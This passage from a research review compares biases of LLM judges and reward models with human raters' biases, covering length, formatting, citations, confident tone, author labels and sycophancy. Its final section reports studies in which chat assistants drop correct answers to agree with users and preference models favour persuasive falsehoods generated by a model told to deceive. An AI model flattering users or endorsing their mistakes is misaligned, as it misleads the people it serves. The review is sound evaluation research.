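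The prompt changed GPT-4o's behaviour more than anything else in the table. Its small preference for short answers became a clear preference for long ones when it had to reason first. Most of the change came before the rubric was added, although the rubric might be expected to favour length because it asks about completeness and depth of reasoning. Soumik suggests that more elaborate prompts may lead judges to see the longer answer as more thorough.

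In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut full answers averaging 485 words to about 40% of their length, so the longer version was also more complete. With the plain prompt, the judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of these pairs. This suggests that Claude and GPT-4o reacted to content, since they showed no clear preference for length when the facts stayed the same. The result is weak evidence that the other three did so, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would also score 100%.

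In 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer meant to be padded came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, so in those 16 the original counted as the "longer" answer.

Nobody collected human votes on these pairs. The nearest human figure comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose raters chose the lengthened version in 33.7% of pairs, or about −0.33 on Soumik's scale. Majority voting exaggerates a preference, so individual raters would be at roughly −0.22. Under the plain prompt, all five judges, including Claude, are above both figures. If the two sets of pairs are comparable, even the judge that most favoured short answers penalised the extra length less than people did. The sets may not be comparable, because different models wrote the answers under different instructions.

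Taken together, the studies suggest that people like longer answers when the extra length adds useful content, and dislike padding. A judge that reacts similarly to both kinds of length would seem to favour padding too much in a rewriting test and length too little in ordinary votes. This fits both Bharadwaj and colleagues' results and Bridge's. Bridge's Arena results also hint at this preference, because every judge has a negative weight on both length and conciseness, as one would expect if people wanted answers with a lot of content and no wasted words. But the conciseness weights are not significant after correction, and the conciseness scores came from GPT-4o-mini, not from people.

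Polyrating remains the exception, because its judge rewarded length more than people did even though the answers were ordinary. The difference between Arena and WildBench questions may explain this, but testing that would require human and judge votes on both sets. To test the larger explanation, researchers could write two versions of the same answer at the same length, one padded and one with more substance, and show both to people and judges.

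### Prompts and newer models

Instructions about length could also affect the comparison. On Chatbot Arena, Bridge told its three open judges (models with publicly available weights) to consider whether an answer was concise, but gave its three GPT judges no such instruction. If that instruction had caused the negative weights, the GPT judges' weights should not be negative, but they range from −0.54 to −2.05, compared with −1.17 to −1.61 for the open judges. The weights are also negative on BigGen Bench, where the prompts contain no general request for concision.

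A judge's age explains little of the difference between judges. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-nano, but its length weight on Chatbot Arena, −0.90, lies between theirs. Soumik's judges were all in use in the same few months of 2025 but still split, with the two Gemini models and Llama on one side and GPT-4o and Claude on the other. None of the judges in the three studies is newer than mid-2025, so the results may not hold for judges used in late 2026.

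### Bold text, lists and markdown

Markdown is a way to format text with symbols, such as asterisks for bold type and hash signs for headings, and chat models use it heavily. As with length, whether judges favour formatting more than people do depends on which kind of formatting and which people a study used.

On Chatbot Arena, all six judges in the Bridge study favoured bold text more than people did, with weights from +0.25 to +0.77. Random error in the judges' scores can't easily explain this, because it would push the weight down if people like bold text at all, as in the length example above. On BigGen Bench, the weights were close to zero, between −0.08 and +0.01. There, people and judges graded single answers against a detailed rubric, whereas Arena visitors picked the answer they liked better. A rubric may leave judges less room to reward bold text, though the two benchmarks also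 differ in their questions.

Neither lists nor headers show a significant gap of this kind. For lists, none of Bridge's weights is significant after correction on either benchmark. This agrees with Bharadwaj and colleagues, who found that reward models closely match people on structured answers. A judge can therefore match people's preference for one kind of formatting and exceed it for another.

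It is hard to change how a judge treats one kind of formatting without affecting how it treats others. In a further test of their method, the Bridge researchers instructed GPT-4o-mini to give lower scores to answers with headers. The instruction apparently made the judge penalise lists even more than headers, with a weight of −3.06 on lists and −1.01 on headers.

Soumik tested markdown as a whole. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions in two versions with the same content, one with markdown and one in plain prose. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. On the scale used for length, the average preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

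Soumik and a volunteer each voted on 30 of the pairs, in random order, to test whether people share this preference. Soumik excluded a third annotator who always chose the first answer. The last column of the table leaves out pairs in which a judge chose neither version.

| Rater | Chose markdown | Chose prose | Markdown share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 63% | 37% | 63% |
| Annotator B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
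| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% | 3% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 57% |

The two annotators chose markdown in 57% of their votes, and four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97% of pairs. Llama had the lowest share of those four, but only because it often chose neither version. When it did choose, it picked markdown in 22 of 23 pairs. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, chose markdown as often as the annotators did on average.

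The 60 human votes came from only two annotators, one of whom designed the study, so they can't represent readers in general. Soumik gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points for the 57%, but this treats the votes as a random sample. The annotators agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about as often as two people choosing at random. They also saw rendered headings and bold type, while a text-based judge receives the asterisks and hash signs themselves, so the materials differed, although the paper claims they matched.

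Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters preferred formatting much more strongly. The majority of three raters chose the structured version in close to 90% of 95 pairs, which corresponds to about 80% of individual votes if raters vote independently and every pair is alike. All four judges look strongly biased when compared with the 57% figure, but compared with 80%, Claude's 83% would look ordinary and only the two Gemini models and Llama's decisive votes would stand out. How much more the judges favour formatting than people do therefore depends mostly on which human figure is right.

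The human figures may differ because Bharadwaj and colleagues asked their raters to attend to formatting and tested mainly lists, whereas Soumik's pairs mixed headings, lists and bold text. The kind of question may also matter. In Soumik's full set, Claude always preferred markdown on mathematical and factual questions and had no preference on creative writing, while GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing (−0.45). Each of these figures rests on only ten questions, but the pattern would fit if formatting helps readers follow a technical answer and interrupts a story. Soumik allows that judges may be responding to a real gain in readability on technical questions, but there are too few human votes to check this by topic.

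Asking judges to reason step by step reduced their preference for markdown, from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude. The same instruction had moved Claude slightly towards longer answers, so a change that makes a judge less sensitive to one surface cue can make it more sensitive to another.

### Readability, repetition and tone

Polyrating also measured several features of the writing itself. The table gives the average effect of each on a model's rating, in points.

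| Feature | People (Chatbot Arena) | Model judge (WildBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | +11 | −4 |
| Repetition | −5 | +9 |
| Formality | −15 | −4 |
| Positive sentiment | +8 | 0 |

The effects of readability and repetition have opposite signs for judges and people, which would make them reversed biases. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that judges prefer denser text, while people prefer text that is easier to read. They measured readability with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is based on sentence and word length.

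The Bridge results don't confirm this reversal. If judges disliked easy text and people liked it, Bridge's weights on reading ease would be negative. They are positive for every judge on both benchmarks, though none is significant after correction. The reversal in Polyrating may therefore come from the different questions in its two datasets.

The result for repetition could partly reflect a preference for length. Dekoninck and colleagues measured repetition as the share of words in an answer that are repeats, which tends to rise with length because long answers reuse common words. Their model includes length as a separate feature, but only as a logarithm. If the judge's preference for length doesn't follow a logarithm exactly, some of it could appear as a preference for repetition. A cleaner test would give people and judges two answers of equal length, one of which repeats itself.

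Formality lowered ratings from both people and model judges, but the effect was about three times as large for people. In Polyrating, positive sentiment raised only people's ratings, while Bridge's several measures of sentiment gave inconsistent results.

On Chatbot Arena, Bridge found that all six judges rewarded creativity and engagement less than people did, and for each judge this was the second-largest gap after length. Bridge suggests this is because visitors come to the site partly to play and nobody told the judges to value creativity. But the prompt for its three open judges asked them to consider "creativity and novelty" where needed, and they still rewarded creativity and engagement less than people did.

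## Do citations, confidence and author labels sway people and judges alike?

Citations, confident wording and author labels can all make an answer seem more trustworthy without improving it. Author labels are the clearest example so far of an amplified bias. When people and models compared the same literary passages, labels saying who wrote each one shifted the models' votes two and a half times as much as people's. For citations, the result depends on which feature is measured and which judge is tested. Human raters and a reward model both penalise expressions of doubt, but they were tested on different texts.

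### Citations in scientific answers

In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied citations by adding fake references to answers and checking whether votes changed, with both people and models as judges. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) instead used regression on votes that people had already cast on ordinary answers with citations.

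Hou and colleagues took most of their data from SciArena, a collection of 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions with votes from 102 researchers. The answers came from 23 chat models, and both answers in a pair drew on the same retrieved documents. A second collection, ResearchQA, supplied 169 pairs with votes from 31 PhD-level annotators. They gave all the pairs, in both orders, to four open judges: Llama 3.3-70B, Gemma 3-27B, Qwen3-30B and Skywork-Critic-70B, the only one specially trained as a judge.

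A chat model that writes better answers may also cite more sources, and a simple regression would then credit the citations with the quality of the writing. To avoid this, Hou and colleagues used a mixed-effects model. Its fixed effects are the same for every pair, while its random effects vary between groups, such as the chat models that wrote the answers or the subjects of the questions. In outline,

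log-odds that the first answer wins = β₁ × (difference in source diversity) + β₂ × (difference in number of citations) + … + adjustments for the groups

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. The remaining terms cover the age of the sources, the length of the answer, and how much of its content is missing from the other answer.

Diversity measures how evenly an answer spreads its citations over its sources. If pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i,

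Diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

An answer with eight citations spread evenly over four sources has a diversity score of 2. If five of the eight cite one source and the other three cite one source each, the score is about 1.55. An answer that cites the same four sources four times each has 16 citations but still scores 2. So when diversity is held constant, a higher citation count mostly means that the answer cites the same sources more often.

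The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes in the SciArena results when its lead on each feature grows by one standard deviation. Figures in italics are not statistically significant.

| Feature | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More diverse sources | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | *+1.4* | *−0.4* | −12.8 |
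| Older sources | *+0.7* | *−0.4* | *−0.4* | *−0.5* | *−0.6* |
| Longer answer | *−1.2* | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | *0.0* |
| More unique content | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |

People and all four judges preferred more diverse sources, and the judges' preference was roughly three to four times as strong. The judges also reacted two to four times as strongly to unique content. As with the length coefficients in Polyrating, a rater who votes more consistently shows larger effects for every feature, so the stronger preference alone doesn't establish that judges amplify the human bias. Relative to content, the judges don't clearly give diversity more weight than people do. The diversity effect divided by the content effect is 0.42 for people and between 0.34 and 0.77 for the judges.

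On ResearchQA, people preferred diverse sources more strongly than the judges did. The effect was +11.7 points for people, +8.8 for Gemma and +7.8 for Llama, the only two judges with a significant result. This preference is therefore a shared bias, if it is a bias at all, and the evidence doesn't establish that judges amplify it.

The judges reacted differently to the number of citations, so no single answer covers them all. On SciArena, people preferred fewer citations, and so did Llama. Skywork reacted more than three times as strongly as people, so it seems to amplify the human preference, while Gemma and Qwen showed no clear preference. The gap between Skywork and Gemma was larger than the gap between people and any of the four judges. On ResearchQA, people again preferred fewer citations (−6.5), but none of the judges reacted significantly.

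Skywork's developers built it from Llama 3.1, an earlier version of the Llama 3.3 judge. The two judges have almost the same diversity effects, but Skywork has no length preference and penalizes extra citations much more strongly. Hou and colleagues suggest that Skywork's different training may explain the missing length preference. The difference between Llama versions could also contribute to these results.

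ResearchQA answers sometimes contain a numbered citation with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never cites. People penalised these mismatches by 10.1 points per standard deviation, while no judge did so significantly. The mismatches are visible in the answer itself, so this difference can't be explained by the fact that the human annotators could open the cited sources and the judges could not.

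The reference list does affect the judges' choices to some extent. In a further test on ResearchQA, Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one answer in each pair but not its text. Changing the publication years or shuffling the words in the titles made every judge less likely to choose that answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Attaching the web addresses to the wrong titles had a smaller effect of 2 to 4 points, which was significant only for Gemma and Skywork.

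Oddly, every judge penalised random wrong years in the past more than years in the future, even though a source can't have been published in the future. A preference for recent sources could explain this, because a random past year will often make a source look older. Some of the real papers and their dates may also have been in the judges' training data. Nobody showed the altered lists to people, so we can't tell from this test whether people react the same way.

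The two collections also show the earlier disagreement about length. On SciArena, three judges rewarded longer answers but people did not. On ResearchQA, length added 21.4 points with people and at most about 11 with any judge. Telling the judges to ignore length made little difference, since on SciArena each kept at least 97% of its original verdicts.

The regression results are all correlations. If people click through to the sources and find that a heavily cited answer misreports them, they will vote against it, and this may appear in the regression as a dislike of citations. Hou and colleagues also prompted the judges to consider "appropriate use of citations", which may have strengthened the judges' reactions.

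### Confident wording

People miss more factual errors in an answer that sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five chat models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used a hidden instruction to make the models sound either uncertain, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", or authoritative and persuasive, and included a baseline without one. Online workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked each answer for errors. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. The table gives the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

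| Tone | Marked by online workers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. They found errors about a tenth as often as the researchers did in assertive answers, and more than half as often in cautious ones. The researchers' percentages match 6 of 48 answers, 12 of 59 and 14 of 57, which are few enough that the rise down the last column could be chance. If the rise is real, Hosking and colleagues' explanation is that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

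A separate group of workers rated overall quality, and their ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Assertiveness may not have caused the higher ratings, since good answers may also sound more assertive. But if raters miss errors in confident answers, they will sometimes favor a confident mistake when they label preferences. Hosking and colleagues tested only people, so their results don't show whether a model judge would miss the same errors.

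Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a similar bias by searching four public preference datasets for hedges, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and assurances, such as "I'm certain it's". Raters mildly disliked hedges, which appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, they chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with an assurance. They did not favor assurances either, choosing assured text slightly less often than plain text.

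Zhou and colleagues then tested an OpenAssistant reward model trained on these collections. They had it score the opening words of possible answers to questions about the capitals of various countries. Plain openings, such as "It's", averaged 4.03, assurances 0.82 and hedges −1.86. The order matches the human choices, but the gaps are far wider. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, these averages imply that a plain opening should beat a hedged one 99.7% of the time. In the human data the difference was 9%, so hedged text still won roughly 45 to 48% of its comparisons with plain text.

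Part of that gap comes from how the reward model was tested. It scored only an opening phrase that didn't name the capital, so the hedge made up most of the scored text. In the human data, a hedge might be a few words in several paragraphs. A fair comparison would give people and the reward model the same complete answers with and without the hedge. Without that comparison, the evidence that the reward model amplifies the human bias is weak, though both biases run in the same direction.

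The case for inheritance is stronger here than for citations, because this reward model was trained on the same labels that show the human bias. But we can't tell from the labels why raters rejected hedged answers. Writers tend to hedge when they know less, so raters may have been rejecting poor content, while the reward model may have learned to penalise hedging itself. One of the four collections has "Synthetic" in its title, so people may not have supplied all of the labels.

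In a further experiment with the same wording, Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine an AI agent answering difficult trivia questions about capitals. The participants saw only the beginning of each answer and decided whether to rely on it or look up the capital later. They relied on both plain statements and assurances nearly 90% of the time, and chose to look up about 90% of hedged answers. The reward model, by contrast, scored plain statements more than three points above assurances. Checking an answer after "I'm not sure" is sensible, so the participants' reaction to hedges is not evidence of bias.

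The effect is easier to see in models' writing than in their judging. Zhou and colleagues found that base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more hedges than assurances, and that the reverse was true of the versions trained with RLHF. This does not necessarily mean that the RLHF versions would judge answers that express doubt more harshly. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Hosking and colleagues gave their test answers to prompted judges.

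### Human-written or AI-generated

Haverals and Martin (2025) did compare people and models directly on author labels, in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*. They took 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote a rival version of each passage from a plain account of the story and a short instruction, such as to rewrite it as science fiction. The researchers then asked 556 people and 13 models which version better matched the named style.

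One group of people saw no author labels. A second group saw true labels, which credited one passage to GPT-4 and the other to Queneau and his translator. A third saw the same labels swapped. Each person saw only one condition, so nobody could notice the labels changing, but every model judged all three. The table gives the share of votes for GPT-4's passage.

| Rater | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Effect of swapping |
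|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

Both people and models chose GPT-4's passage more often when it was labeled as human-written. The effect was 2.5 times as large for the models, and every model showed a larger effect than people did. Measured by Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, the effect was 0.28 for people and ranged from 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

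Citations may have swayed the model judges more than people because the models vote more consistently. That explanation works less well for author labels, because a more consistent voter should also react more strongly to the passages themselves. One of the 30 styles was a lipogram, in this case a text written without the letter *e*. Queneau's translator avoided the letter, but GPT-4's version contained nine *e*s. Across the two labelled conditions, the models still chose GPT-4's version in 46% of their runs, compared with 28% of people's votes.

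The models' votes on the lipogram also varied with the label. They chose the faulty version in 11 of 38 runs when it was correctly labeled as GPT-4's work, and in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as a human's. GPT-4o mini's explanation for its choice was even that the passage left out the letter *e*. People chose the faulty version less often under the human label, in 6 of 33 votes compared with 12 of 31, but with so few votes the difference could be chance.

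On average, the labels sway models more than people, but this doesn't hold for every style. For a passage in Cockney dialect, swapping the labels shifted the models' votes by 67 points and people's by 12. For one in a stereotypically feminine voice, it shifted the models' votes by 8 points and people's by 21. Nearly all the models preferred Queneau's feminine passage whatever the label, so swapping the labels could change few of their votes.

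Queneau's name could have impressed the raters more than the fact that he was human. To check, Haverals and Martin reran the models with labels contrasting "an award-winning AI" with "a human", and then with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". Both versions produced effects of similar size. The researchers didn't repeat these tests with people, so we don't know how strongly neutral labels would affect them. The models also had to explain their choices, while people only voted. Asking a judge for reasons can change its preferences, as Soumik found with length.

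In a second experiment, 14 models judged versions of the passages that each of the 14 had written. Swapping the labels moved their votes by 25.8 points on average, less than in the first experiment. This shows that the effect doesn't depend on a peculiarity of GPT-4's writing.

How much more labels sway models than people also depends on which human study is used for comparison. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues tested people on rephrased text, news summaries and persuasive writing. Their raters couldn't tell human and AI text apart without labels, but they favoured text labelled "Human Generated" by a preference score of over 30%, even when the labels were false. That score may not be on the same scale as Haverals and Martin's 13.7 points, but if it is, people can react to labels about as strongly as the 13 models did, at least on some kinds of writing.

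People's stated opinions can also differ from what they do. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) asked 654 people to assess a short story labelled as written by a human or by AI. Participants gave the AI-labelled story lower ratings, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much to finish it. A model judge gives only a verdict, which can't be compared with its behaviour in this way.

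Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed a cultural prejudice in training, because they saw AI writing mentioned alongside criticism and RLHF taught them to treat human judgement as the standard. They didn't test either idea. Ordinary preference data seem an unlikely source for the bias. Workers usually choose between two unlabelled answers that both came from models, so a reward model can't learn from those choices that raters prefer a human author. The bias could instead come from what people have written about AI, which would make it human in origin but not inherited from raters. The experiment therefore shows that the models share the human bias and amplify it, but the cause is unknown.

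### Experts, unknown sources and old answers

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested a wider range of labels, but only on two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A sentence in the prompt attributed an answer to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source, or dated it to 1950 or 2025. The test used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the forum site Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. People wrote all of them, so a label naming a language model was always false.

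The table shows the change in the first answer's share of votes when the two labels are swapped. A positive number means the judge favoured the label named first.

| Labels | GPT-4o, questions | Gemini, questions | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or language model | +4 | +6 | +16 | +22 |
| Human or unknown | +7 | +3 | +14 | +6 |
| Language model or unknown | +4 | +5 | +4 | +5 |
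| Expert or unknown | +18 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2025 or 1950 | +30 | +16 | +16 | +4 |

The first row is calculated the same way as the label-swapping effect in Haverals and Martin's experiment. On stories, both judges reacted more strongly than the people in that experiment (13.7 points) but less strongly than its models (34.3). On factual questions, they reacted less strongly than those people did to literary passages. The amplification found with Queneau's passages may therefore not extend to factual answers, which a judge can assess on more than taste. No people voted on these pairs, so the test can't show whether the judges match or amplify human bias for any of the labels.

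Several of the effects are also small. With 100 pairs, a four-point shift means the judge changed its choice in a net four pairs, which might not happen again with a different hundred. Like a comparison of skews, the net figure omits individual changes that cancel each other out.

Marioriyad and colleagues found that the judges never gave a label as a reason for their verdicts and instead cited clarity, fluency or completeness. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports the same order of preference, from expert to human to language model to unknown source, and again the judges' explanations almost never mentioned the labels. A judge's explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether a label swayed the verdict.

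Preferring the newer date can be reasonable, since a factual answer from 1950 may well be out of date and a careful person might also mark it down. Both judges reacted to the date more on questions than on stories, as one would expect if they were allowing for this. But GPT-4o still shifted by 16 points on stories, where the year of writing has little bearing on quality. In Hou and colleagues' data, the age of an answer's sources had no significant effect on people or on any judge. Raters there had much less to react to than a 75-year gap, since about 80% of the citations were to work published after 2019.

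## Is the taste for agreement copied from human raters?

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is the bias that researchers most often trace to human feedback. In the usual account, people prefer answers that agree with them, and training passes this preference to a reward model and then to a chat model. A chat model used as a judge will share the bias only if it also favours sycophantic answers addressed to someone else.

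Much of the evidence for this account comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They first showed that five chat assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user objected, and praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. They then looked for the cause in human votes and in a preference model trained on those votes.

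### What the votes reward

The votes came from hh-rlhf, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowd-workers marked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature counted:

P(A over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry rule. Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are alike. Each α is the feature's weight.

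No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. An answer that matched the user's beliefs but was otherwise equal to its rival would therefore win at most about 56 votes in 100. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, although an authoritative tone had a larger one in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

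But agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They applied this to hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, whose annotators were in five countries. The last column of the table follows from the others.

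| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less | Wins for the more agreeable answer, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and appears mostly where agreement is appropriate. On valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer led by about 14 points in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena. But the Arena votes don't fit the second part of that conclusion well. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in hh-rlhf and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

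Raters may also reward a gentle manner more than agreement itself. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but they accepted the user's framing of the problem no more often than the rejected ones.

All these counts rely on a model to recognise sycophancy, and people agree only moderately about what it is. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), two researchers scored 100 answers from Anthropic's data on a five-point scale. Their agreement was 0.40 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and a model's agreement with them was 0.32. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader did better on its own test, matching the majority label of three of their paper's authors on 92% of 299 items. Random grading errors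 tend to make a preference look weaker, so agreement may affect votes somewhat more than estimated.

### When the user is wrong

Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment in which agreeing with the user was always a mistake. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and had a user state each one and ask for comment. There were three kinds of answer. One argued that the user was right, another, which they called helpful, corrected the user and explained why, and the third corrected the user without explanation, for example by saying "I don't think that's right."

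The preference model used to train Claude 2 chose the sycophantic answer over the bare correction 95% of the time. This is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it looks, because the sycophantic answer was a full paragraph and the bare correction was a single sentence. The model usually preferred the helpful correction to the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Five crowd-workers voted on each of these pairs. They also usually preferred the helpful correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

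People and the preference model therefore share a weakness, but it may not be a taste for agreement. The crowd-workers did not write the mistaken claims, and they had instructions not to look anything up. A worker who shares the mistaken belief that the sun looks yellow from space would choose the sycophantic answer because it seems true, regardless of whom it agrees with.

The sycophantic answers were also unusually persuasive. The researchers told a model to "deceive and fool humans", generated 4,096 attempts for each misconception and kept the one that another preference model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the corrections. The experiment is good evidence that people and a preference model can prefer a convincing falsehood to the truth, but weaker evidence that either favors flattery itself.

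### From the preference model to behaviour

If the preference model rewards sycophancy, choosing answers by its scores should make a chat model more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues tested this by having a model generate up to 32 answers to each prompt and keeping the highest-scoring one. Sycophancy fell on two of their measures: adopting a user's wrong answer, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

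Reinforcement learning gave a different result. As training went on, Claude 2 increasingly repeated users' mistakes about poems and matched its feedback on a text to the user's opinion of it. Another model, trained with a different preference model, became more sycophantic in its feedback and answers but showed no clear trend in how often it repeated users' mistakes about poems.

The preference model could have done more to discourage sycophancy. It selected less sycophantic answers when the researchers put a request for truthful answers in front of the conversation. They also had the preference model choose among answers from a model that they had told to deceive. For the hardest misconceptions, the best-scoring of 4,096 answers was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A selector that always picked a truthful answer if there was one would have reduced this to about 25%.

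Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier training probably contributed too. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with three small open models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. These models first learn to predict text, then to imitate example answers to instructions (supervised fine-tuning), and finally learn from preference pairs.

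One test gives the model a user's background and opinion, then asks which of two positions the model supports. A neutral model would side with the user half the time. The table shows how often each model sided with the user.

| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
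| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

All three models sided with the user more than 70% of the time before they were trained on any preference labels. OLMo's rate rose most after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can check.

Across three tests and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues stress that the models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores afterward. On the opinion test, this comparison understates the contribution of preferences, because a neutral model would score 50% rather than 0%. Measured from 50%, Tülu had 83% of its later sycophancy before preference training, so the preference pairs added a noticeable amount.

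Human votes may also have influenced the models earlier than the table suggests, because many of the example answers used in fine-tuning came from leading commercial models that had already been through preference training. In all three families, the chosen answers in the preference data were on average closer than the rejected ones to an internal pattern that Yang and colleagues associate with sycophancy. The labels therefore seem to push models towards agreement, but much of the behaviour is already present before preference training.

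### Reward models match people, prompted judges do not

The evidence above doesn't show how chat models vote when they act as judges. The best evidence on that is a comparison by Bharadwaj and colleagues, in which people chose the sycophantic version about 50% of the time, reward models slightly less often, and prompted judges 75–85% of the time. The human figure is based on 85 usable pairs and has a margin of error of about 11 points, which is too small to explain the gap between people and judges. The reward models' overall rate was close to that of people, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of individual pairs.

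The prompted judges favoured agreement, but the reward models did not. If this preference came from human labels, it should be clearest in the reward models, because they learn from preference labels directly. This suggests that something other than the labels adds to the judges' preference, such as the base model's training text or the example answers used in fine-tuning.

However, the reward models and the judges were trained on different data. The three judges were commercial models, whose developers may have used labels that favour agreement more strongly. The reward models' training data included OffsetBias, a collection designed to make evaluators less biased. A fair test would train a reward model and a chat model from the same base model on the same labels, then prompt the chat model to judge.

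Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried changing the labels by further training the reward models on 500 new pairs, in which a sycophantic version of the rejected answer was labelled worse than the chosen answer. The models then chose sycophantic answers 7.9 points less often, but the margin of error was about 15 points either way. Their disagreement with people rose slightly, to 44.4%. The models had already chosen sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, so training them against sycophancy could be expected to increase the disagreement.

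Other reward models defer to users far more often. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often a reward model that had picked the correct answer switched to a wrong one after the user suggested it. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the rate was 86.9% for a model built on DeBERTa, 59.6% for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and 25.2% for the larger Skywork-Qwen-8B. The near-neutral result on opinions therefore doesn't hold for reward models in general. We can't tell from these rates whether people would defer as often.

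A judge's instructions can also add a preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on scores from judges using these rubrics, and compared it with versions trained on rubrics favouring the opposite of each value.

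After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests under the first kind of rubric and 36.9% under the second. The effect was consistent across all 20 values but small, even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions. Rubrics can't explain the excess that Bharadwaj and colleagues found, because they asked only which response was better.

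### The user and the onlooker

The human figure of 50% comes from raters who judged answers to other people's opinions. When an answer praised the user for saying modern art is lazy, the rater was reading praise for someone else. A person who had expressed that opinion might have voted differently.

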